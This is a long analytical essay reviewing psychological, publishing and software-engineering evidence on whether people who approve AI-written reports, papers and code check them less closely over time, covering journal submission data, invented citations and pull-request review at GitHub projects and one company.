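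A newer explanation puts more weight on attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in 10% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the task or about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, how common the targets were added little to their predictions of misses.

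Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains everything, partly because of the earlier research. They also didn't control whose mind wandered, so something else, such as finding the task hard, could have caused both the daydreaming and the misses. But their participants also raised more false alarms when their minds wandered. A shift in the criterion would have increased misses while reducing false alarms, so the rise in both suggests that participants lost sensitivity.

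The right remedy depends on which account is correct. A bored reviewer may need shorter sessions or more varied work, while a reviewer who has learned to expect no errors may need a reason to expect some, which is hard to supply. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only a burst of searches with frequent targets and feedback on every answer worked, and it also increased false alarms, as a shift in the criterion would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

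### When rarity makes people stricter

Rarity can also push the criterion the other way. In a 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues, people viewed a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each one was blue. At first, about half were blue. When the researchers reduced that share to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to stay consistent.

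As clearly unethical proposals for scientific studies became rare, people started to reject ambiguous ones they would previously have let through. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, and they also found it with threatening faces. Judging proposals is much closer to reviewing drafts than looking for a T among Ls is, and the effect predicts that reviewers will become stricter as bad work becomes rarer.

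Feedback seems to largely determine which of the opposite predictions holds. Levari's participants never learned whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues, as Caruso and colleagues recount, ran similar tasks with and without feedback. People's idea of the rare category widened without feedback, but with it they became reluctant to use the category, as in baggage screening. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" without feedback start to wonder whether they have the category right, while people who keep hearing that "no" was correct learn to expect it.

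Across the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, immediate feedback after each answer was also associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target". But withholding feedback did not reliably make searchers stricter. When people looked for cancerous blood cells or road hazards without feedback, the usual bias towards "no" mostly disappeared, but no opposite bias replaced it. People seem most likely to apply a stricter standard when they judge something that comes in degrees.

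Most approvers get little feedback, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect and allow concept change. But they may treat silence as feedback. If nobody complains about the last 50 reports, an editor can easily conclude that all 50 were fine. The experiments don't test this, because their participants either got feedback or knew they hadn't.

The type of fault probably matters too. Arguments can be more or less convincing, so an editor who no longer sees terrible ones may start sending back mediocre ones. Concept change wouldn't help her notice a citation to a study that doesn't exist, because that fault isn't a matter of degree. A reviewer whose idea of a bad argument has widened also sends back some work that was good enough, so a stricter bar isn't always better.

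### Fluent prose

People tend to believe what is easy to read. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements that each placed a town in a country, and asked whether they were true. They printed some in colours that stood out against the background and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the easier-to-read statements true more often.

Unlike tailoring in a freelancer's cover letter, which was once a useful clue, ease of reading carried no information in this experiment, yet it still swayed people. A reviewer who knows that AI makes every draft read smoothly might still feel that the draft is right. But the experiment used coloured one-line statements, and the result may not hold for a 20-page report.

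Making text harder to read doesn't seem to make people check it more carefully. In a 2007 experiment, 40 students made fewer mistakes on trick questions printed in a faint, awkward font, but researchers who later pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants found no such benefit.

More recent work suggests that fluent help from a language model affects how well people think they understand something. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes a study of office-type work in which people who had such help felt strongly that they understood the work but learned the least. A reviewer who feels this way has little reason to look anything up.

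Fluency can affect both a reviewer's sensitivity and her criterion. If every draft seems a little more trustworthy than it should, she needs more evidence before she objects, so her criterion is more lenient. She also can't use clumsy writing as a clue to weak work, which lowers her sensitivity. Neither effect depends on how rare errors are, so both would be as strong for a fluent model that is wrong half the time as for one that is nearly always right.

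### Do these effects carry over to language models?

Complacency is the explanation most likely to apply to AI output, because the older experiments already studied people checking a machine. Some evidence also suggests that better AI makes complacency worse. In a 2022 field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI. This result may not fully apply to editing AI drafts, because an editor can't ignore a draft as easily as a recruiter can ignore a recommendation.

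Visual search is a less certain guide to how people review AI drafts. Someone looking for a T knows what it looks like and finishes in seconds, while a reviewer may spend half an hour on a draft without knowing what kind of mistake to look for, and the mistake may be an omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Chen and colleagues had AI models look for planted faults. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can only check for omissions it can think of. The test didn't involve people, but the argument applies to them too.

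The same paper cites a 2026 comparison that is closer to real review. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written clinical notes from five countries, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Different definitions of an error may explain some of that gap. When another team applied an automated judge to 100 notes under two definitions, the error rate it reported fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, so changing the definition can produce a gap as big as the one between the clinicians and the automated reviewer. Without an agreed list of the real errors, nobody can say how much of that gap comes from a difference in how well they detect errors.

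AI may also weaken reviewers' sensitivity to errors more slowly, by changing what they know. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI left the developers worse at reading code and finding bugs in it, and on average saved them no significant time. A break doesn't restore missing knowledge the way it restores attention. But these developers were learning something new, and an experienced reviewer may lose much less.

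None of these studies varied how often a language model was wrong and counted the errors reviewers missed, which would directly test whether the rarity of errors itself matters. Doctors miss errors in messages AI drafts for them, and code reviewers may get used to approving code, but people also missed errors in human work when errors were common. An experiment could settle much of this by giving comparable reviewers the same faulty drafts, mixed with either many sound drafts or few.

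### Does accountability make people check?

If reviewers miss errors because they leave the checking to the machine, making them accountable for the result might help. The usual evidence is *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which reports two experiments with automated aids in simulated flights, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was right, and they made fewer errors.

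In a 1998 paper on airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. They found a difference only when they compared pilots by how accountable the pilots later said they felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is responsible won't change much.

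Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites more encouraging experiments, from 2000 and 2017, in which accountability improved performance. In the 2000 experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but accountability for narrower goals such as speed did not help. This suggests that holding reviewers accountable only for clearing the backlog would not help them catch errors.

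In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some read general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility didn't. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

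The warning may not help much on its own. Skitka's students also knew that their aid could fail, and they still missed 41% of the events it didn't announce. *Trusting the Tool* points to a more demanding remedy from earlier research, which is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Before opening a draft report, an editor could write down the three figures she expects it to contain and roughly how large they should be. This takes a few minutes, so reviewers with long queues will be the first to skip it.

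Bodkin and colleagues cite the 1996 result to support what they call comprehension audits, in which AI researchers would have to explain AI-written work to an independent auditor without AI's help. Work on a contribution would stop until the researchers could explain it. The 1996 result is weak support, because imposed accountability did not change how the airline pilots performed. But an audit would also test whether researchers understand the work, and someone who had approved code without reading it would find it hard to answer questions about it for an hour.

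## Has the bar fallen for reports, articles and scientific papers?

Most of the evidence on AI writing is about what people send, not what organizations accept, and the first can get worse without the second changing. If the number of weak drafts doubles and reviewers reject all the extra ones, they have more work but the bar hasn't fallen. Companies rarely record which drafts they rejected, so there is little evidence about workplace documents besides surveys and a few public failures. Journals and conferences record submissions and decisions, and some of them publish the figures.

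### Documents at work

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, gave the name workslop to AI-generated work that looks finished but has too little substance to be useful. In August and September 2025, the researchers, from Stanford University and the leadership coaching company BetterUp, surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. They found that 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and some admitted to sending it.

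Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About 40% of the workslop came from coworkers, and 18% went from staff to their managers. Each instance took the recipient just under two hours to deal with. Respondents estimated that this was about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work without AI.

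BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to the 40% of employees who receive workslop. Applied to all 10,000, it would come to $22 million a year.

The survey can't show whether the bar has fallen, because it asked about a single month, and people wrote empty memos long before ChatGPT. Respondents also decided for themselves what was AI-generated and what lacked substance. Much of the workslop passed between colleagues, where often nobody formally approves the work. The 18% that went up to managers matters more here, but the published figures don't include what the managers did with it. A manager who spends two hours repairing a report before it goes to a client keeps the bar where it was by doing extra work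 herself, but if she sends it on unchanged, the bar may have dropped.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in workslop. In one infographic, it describes the causes as solvable leadership problems and then recommends its own platform. The answers may still be honest, but the cost estimates deserve some caution.

In a much larger survey, 32,352 workers in 47 countries answered questions about their own habits. Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne conducted it with the consulting firm KPMG for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

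These authors' answers matter to approvers because a reviewer usually assumes that the author has read the draft, and checks it as a second reader. If the author hasn't read it, the reviewer is the first person to do so and may not know it. The survey is still weak evidence of drift, because the 66% doesn't separate people who skipped a check once from people who skip it every day. It also doesn't separate documents that need checking from those where skipping the check is sensible, such as a lunch invitation.

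In the same year, unchecked AI text got into a report for the Australian government. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book credited to a real law professor. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte replaced the report with a version that disclosed the use of a language model and listed 127 references instead of 141. The firm repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

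The invented references had passed every check Deloitte made before delivery and every check the department made before publication. Looking up every reference was probably never routine at either place, so reviewers may not have skipped a step. Human consultants can be careless with sources, but they seldom invent a book, so glancing down the list was once enough. If the drafts changed while the check stayed the same, errors could go undetected even though nobody had lowered their standards.

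### More submissions

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the committee overseeing the reviews tripled to 28,000 people. Many of them were presumably newcomers. Graduate students and junior researchers do much of the work of peer review, without pay.

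AAAI removed papers that broke its submission rules and reviewed the rest. Its acceptance rate then fell, which looks like a rising bar.

| | 2025 conference | 2026 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 12,957 | 23,680 |
| Papers accepted | 3,032 | 4,167 |
| Acceptance rate | 23.4% | 17.6% |

But the acceptance rate would also fall if the bar stayed the same and the additional papers were weaker. The conference reviewed 10,723 more papers than the year before and accepted 1,135 more. Suppose the rest of the pool was as good as in 2025. Then the bar stayed the same only if about 11% of the additional papers were good enough to be accepted in 2025. The bar rose if more of them were that good and fell if fewer were. We can't tell which happened from the counts, because they don't measure the papers' quality.

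Submissions have kept growing since then. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, put submissions to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) at 60,000, more than in all earlier years combined, according to a table by Denny Zhou that Hiemstra shared. Some were plainly unfinished. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) lists 20 that contained blank placeholders or notes that results were made up and needed replacing with real measurements. One described its values as "simulated placeholder results". Shah collected clear cases rather than estimating a rate, and cautions that they don't prove AI was involved. The cases show what authors were willing to submit, but reviewers had not yet decided on any of them.

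Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. After authors started using a language model for writing, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who hadn't, depending on the repository.

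Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished writing is still a sign of quality. They scored the complexity of each abstract's writing from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal.

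This measures the quality of submitted work by reviewers' decisions, so it can't show whether the reviewers' own standards slipped. Elaborate prose didn't earn AI-assisted papers better scores, which is mildly reassuring about reviewers' ability to judge quality. The data end in mid-2024, though, and later models write better and can do far more of the research.

### What one journal's editors did

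The management journal Organization Science has the fullest record of both submissions and decisions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They are editors at the journal, so they were partly judging their own work. They scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, from 0% for human writing to 100% for AI writing. Submissions had risen by 42%, and AI-assisted papers accounted for nearly all the increase.

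The table covers papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT. An invitation to revise is the usual step before acceptance.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors turned away most of the heavily AI-written papers at the first screen. The last column somewhat exaggerates the gap, because about a tenth of the heavily AI-written papers had neither a rejection nor an invitation yet, compared with 4% of the human-written ones. Among papers that got a decision after review, 15% of the most AI-heavy received an invitation, compared with 23% of the human-written.

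Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors rejected papers because they recognized AI text. If they are right, editors could still tell weak papers from strong ones, even though AI had made fluent academic prose easy to produce. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, however, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that authors with weaker papers may use AI more, rather than AI making their papers weaker.

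As its queue of papers grew, the journal went from six deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, so the number of papers per editor stayed level or fell. But the editors are all volunteers, and "the humans are getting tired," according to the editorial. A journal also can't double its editors every few years.

Gartenberg and colleagues report a clear decline in the writing quality of submitted work. They mainly measured quality with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the same formula to measure complexity, and found that harder prose was associated with success among human-written preprints. Both teams found AI prose harder to read, but whether that makes a paper worse depends on whether one takes the formula to measure quality or complexity.

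The bar for accepted papers seems to have held. Nearly all the abstracts the journal has published score below 15% for AI. But a human-written paper isn't necessarily a good one, and recent submissions have had little time to reach print. The study also doesn't compare the human-written papers that editors accept now with those they accepted in 2021, so the table could look the same even if editors had become more lenient towards every paper.

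A rejected paper can also appear in another journal. The researchers found 1.9% of the most AI-heavy papers that Organization Science rejected in other journals, compared with 0.8% of the rejected human-written ones. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, and none of them appeared in a selective journal. Still, one journal can maintain its standards while more weak work gets published overall.

### Errors in accepted papers

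*To Err Is Human* (2025) comes closest to measuring accepted quality over time. The study used the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated figure, in 2,500 papers from a journal and two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. The average number of mistakes GPT-5 found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83.2% of them.

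Using one checker for every year is a strength, because people's idea of an error may change over time. Most of the mistakes were minor. Part of the rise probably comes from longer papers, which have more room for errors, and the period starts before ChatGPT. Distinguishing weaker reviewing from submissions with more errors would require running the checker on rejected papers too.

Published work contained errors before AI too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real, including one in a 2023 paper of his own. He writes that mathematicians are "kind of used to this" and rarely correct such mistakes in public.

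Invented references are easier to count, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, checked 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in about 1% of them. Fortune (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier the company had found another 50 in papers still under review at ICLR, where reviewers had already missed them. In biomedicine, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* cites an analysis by Maxim Topaz in The Lancet that found fabricated references in one in 277 papers indexed in 2026.

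The false citations counted in the NeurIPS and Lancet figures are certainly escaped errors, since they appeared in accepted work. But they don't show that reviewers check less than they used to. Conference reviewers read for the argument and the experiments, and few ever looked up 50 references one by one. As with the Deloitte report, existing checks missed a new kind of fault. A false citation is also weak evidence that the paper's results are wrong, although it does suggest that the authors didn't read their own reference list.

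This explanation becomes less convincing with time. In 2023 a reviewer might reasonably not have thought to check for invented references, but by 2026 they were widely known in the field. A journal that still doesn't check for them has accepted the risk, whether deliberately or by default. ICLR hired GPTZero to screen later submissions for them. There is less sign of concern after papers are published. Glynn (2024) collected published papers that contained undeclared AI text and found that journals had corrected few of them.

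### Reviewers who use AI

Peer reviewers are using AI to save time too. In November 2025, Pangram ran its detector over about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. It classified 21% as entirely AI-generated and found some sign of AI in more than half. A reviewer who has AI write the whole review may not have read the paper, so these figures bear on how closely papers are scrutinized. They don't measure the quality of the papers submitted or accepted. Some reviewers will have read the paper carefully and used AI only to turn their notes into prose, and the detector can't distinguish their reviews from ones written without reading the paper.

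AI-assisted reviews may have lowered the bar for acceptance at the 2024 ICLR conference. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers. The AI-assisted reviews tended to give higher scores. Among papers close to the cutoff, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The study was observational, however, so the reviewers who used AI may have been more generous to begin with.

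*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some reviewers were forbidden any use of language models, and others could use them for limited help. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

The experiment tested the policies rather than the use of AI itself. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that the policy prohibited. The two groups may therefore have used AI much more similarly than their policies would suggest. Reviewers could also miss more errors without decisions changing, because most papers are accepted or rejected for reasons other than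 a single mistake.

Gartenberg and colleagues found some evidence for that possibility at the journal Organization Science. They compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. They found no sign that AI-written reviews changed which papers the journal rejected, perhaps because editors ignored those reviews. The editors' extra work may so far have made up for the reduced attention to data. But if one of three reviews is AI-written, an editor who relies on the other two has less scrutiny to work with, and nobody else is likely to go back to the data.

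### Rules without enforcement

The written rules for scientific papers have become stricter. On arXiv, the main preprint repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, authors who post unchecked AI output now risk a one-year suspension. Examples of such output include invented references and leftover instructions from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). An earlier rule, from October 2025, requires surveys and opinion papers in the computer science section to have already been accepted by a journal or conference after peer review (Singh, 2025).

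Journals have also begun to require authors to disclose their use of AI, but some do not enforce the requirement. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes being asked within two months to review three papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but in each case the authors had disclosed nothing or had understated their use. When Munger told the editors, they said each time that they would do nothing about it, although he could mention it in his review. Some editors said that the publisher had ruled out formal enforcement.

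This is the clearest example so far of editors tolerating more rather than checking less, because they knew about the breach and let the paper continue. It doesn't establish that they accepted worse papers, since the reviewers could still recommend rejection. It is also one person's account of three manuscripts, and he identified the AI writing by reading it, so he may have been wrong about how much there was. If a publisher really did forbid enforcement, that was a deliberate policy rather than gradual drift, though authors and readers wouldn't know about it.

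Munger proposes that editors reject papers before review for bad writing alone, which doesn't require detecting AI. He estimates that this takes a twentieth of the time of a full review. Editors at Organization Science were already doing something close to this. Munger has also become much less willing to review for journals that send such papers to reviewers. If other reviewers feel the same, editors who screen less strictly will have fewer reviewers to catch what they let through.

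### Fewer errors in new mathematics

AI can also improve papers before anyone reviews them. Several computer science conferences have offered authors a Google tool that comments privately on a draft. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors who used it at ICML. Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments. The respondents may have been the most satisfied users, and Google staff helped to write the announcement, but these authors still repaired work they had been about to submit.

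There are signs of a larger effect in mathematics. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how he and four colleagues checked arXiv papers. They had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol pick out each paper's main theorems and search for counterexamples, or cases in which a theorem fails. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

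| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Gap in the wording, clear intention | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The share of papers with a major error fell by three quarters, from 39 of 656 to two of 137. At the old rate, about eight of the newer papers would have had one. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but two papers are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, which could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5%. The rise in the share of papers with no counterexample at all, from 234 of 656 to 83 of 137, is more certain.

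Gehrunger favors the explanation that authors had begun to check their drafts with AI and fix what it found. Colleagues have told him they do this. He also suggests that newer papers contain more AI-generated mathematics, in which mistakes may be harder for a model to detect. More than a quarter of the papers posted in August and September acknowledged using AI.

If authors are fixing their mistakes, new papers really are better. But an author who checks a draft with the same model as the researchers, or a similar one, removes only the errors that the researchers' test can find, so the measured error rate would fall faster than the true one. A search for counterexamples also can't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem.

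This is also evidence about submitted rather than accepted work. Papers on arXiv aren't peer reviewed, so no referee had approved these theorems. Cleaner drafts could lead journals to expect more, if referees get used to papers that have already been checked and start sending back those that haven't, but they could equally make referees complacent.

The results don't contradict the rising error counts in AI conference papers, because those counts cover a different field and end in 2025, before the latest models. If mathematicians refereed a few dozen papers from each period without knowing the dates, their reviews would show how much of the improvement is real.

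## Do programmers approve AI-written code with less scrutiny?

Software projects keep a fuller record of review than most journals do. GitHub, a code-hosting site, keeps every pull request with each reviewer's comments and decision, so researchers can follow the same reviewer for months and see whether she becomes easier to satisfy. But the record doesn't include how long anyone spent reading. An approval without comments can follow an hour of study or a glance at the title, and a comment can be a serious objection or a quibble about a variable's name.

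### The same reviewers, months later

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who reviewed the work of AI coding agents between January and July 2025. They used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. They took the 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

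Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Over the same period, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done. From the least experienced group to the most experienced, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

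The difference between the least and most experienced groups probably exaggerates how much any one person changed. The median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews. If the researchers sorted everyone's reviews together, as their description suggests, the reviews in the most experienced group come mainly from a few dozen heavy reviewers, who may have been more lenient from the start. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews largely avoids this problem, and comments fell significantly in that comparison too.

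Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation. They suggest that reviewers who approve many changes without any trouble gradually stop looking closely, much as psychologists found that people monitoring machines become complacent. Some of the evidence comes from human-written code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written code in 37.8% of reviews and AI code in 30.7%. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for AI code, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everything. The July rate for human-written code, 22.2%, is uncertain because it comes from only 207 reviews, but AI code already had the higher approval rate by June.

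The reversal could have happened without reviewers lowering their standard for AI code. If programmers gave agents more of the easy jobs and kept the hard ones, AI code would have become easier to approve and human-written code harder. Yu and colleagues point out that the typical AI pull request didn't get smaller, but a short change can be riskier than a long one.

The AI code may also have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Better code would earn more approvals and fewer comments, which is the pattern they found. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as closely, so the number of comments wouldn't fall. But comments usually point out something wrong or unclear, so even a reviewer who reads every line would leave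 fewer of them on better code.

The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. Some of this correlation probably follows from approval itself, since reviews that approve a change usually contain fewer objections.

The study also counted approvals per review instead of per pull request. A pull request often takes more than one review, because the reviewer comments, the author revises, and the reviewer looks again and approves. The early rate works out to about 3.3 reviews per approval, and the late rate to about 2.7. If agents started to get things right in fewer rounds, the approval rate would rise even if reviewers accepted exactly the same pull requests.

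The researchers tested whether better agents explain the rise by fitting a model for each reviewer that included both the date and the number of reviews completed so far. Approvals followed experience much more than the date, whereas improving agents should have raised approvals for new and experienced reviewers alike. But a reviewer's experience also grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 17 reviews.

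Experience can also improve the code that a reviewer receives. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analyzed the same dataset and found that people who take part in reviewing AI code are often steering the agent rather than evaluating finished work. Someone who has learned to give an agent clear instructions gets better code and has fewer corrections to write. Approvals would then rise with experience, but only for AI code, even if reviewers checked it as carefully as before.

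The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests mostly sat in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. A queue is plausible with a growing workload, but the data include only the times when a pull request was opened and reviewed, so reviewers could have spent more or less time reading. The study shows that people came to approve AI code more readily, but not whether the code justified it. An expert could help to answer that by grading a sample of early and late pull requests without knowing their dates.

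### A company that ordered twice the output

Open-source reviewers are often volunteers, and nobody sets them a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm that did set one. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The study covered 802 developers, who wrote 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

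The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because more people were writing code. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

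The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without a written comment stayed at around half.

The table gives rough counts behind the shares, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase, because the shares alone make it look as though reviewers stopped doing their job.

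| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With only a silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on roughly the same number. He et al. found the same pattern among individuals. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Nearly all of the additional code was approved without comment or got no human review. The number of pull requests that no person looked at rose about ninefold.

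Some of this was due to policy, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The silent approvals, where a person approved a change without comment, are harder to classify. Automatic approval would presumably take over mostly simple changes that used to get silent approvals, so their share should have fallen. But it hardly moved, while the share with comments fell by 18 percentage points. Some changes that would once have drawn a comment probably got a silent approval instead.

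If programmers do approve AI-written code with less scrutiny, this is the best candidate for drift in the code evidence, because the order set a target for output, while He and colleagues mention no decision about how much of the code people should read. But a reviewer may also stay silent because the AI reviewer has already raised her point. Bots wrote about half of the comments at the company, and a person who reads a bot's objection and checks the fix has reviewed the code without leaving a comment.

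Reviewers checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They were also no less likely to get a human review. The fall in scrutiny seems to have affected all code, whether or not AI wrote it. The comparison is weaker towards the end of the study period, when only about a tenth of pull requests lacked the label and those may have been unusual.

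The fall in the merge rate from 91% to 85% is also mildly reassuring, because lower standards for the same work would have raised it. But the rate may have fallen because authors abandoned more of their pull requests once new ones took little effort to produce.

Careful review did not get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to merging or closing. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across the company shrank because a smaller share of changes received careful review, so a manager watching only the overall delay would have missed the slower reviews.

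He et al. studied AI coding at a company where conditions were unusually favorable. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. Companies with older code or tighter budgets may get less extra output from AI, which would put less pressure on their reviewers.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits, also measured human review in a much larger group of projects. Their sample includes 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Between those periods, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled.

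About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a review from a person other than the author, the same as in early 2024. For pull requests with detectable AI use, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally.

For example, suppose ten people each submit ten AI-written pull requests, and colleagues review 80% of them. An eleventh person submits 100, and colleagues review 60%. Overall, colleagues review 70% of the pull requests, but the average review rate per person is 78%, because the eleventh person has the same weight as everyone else.

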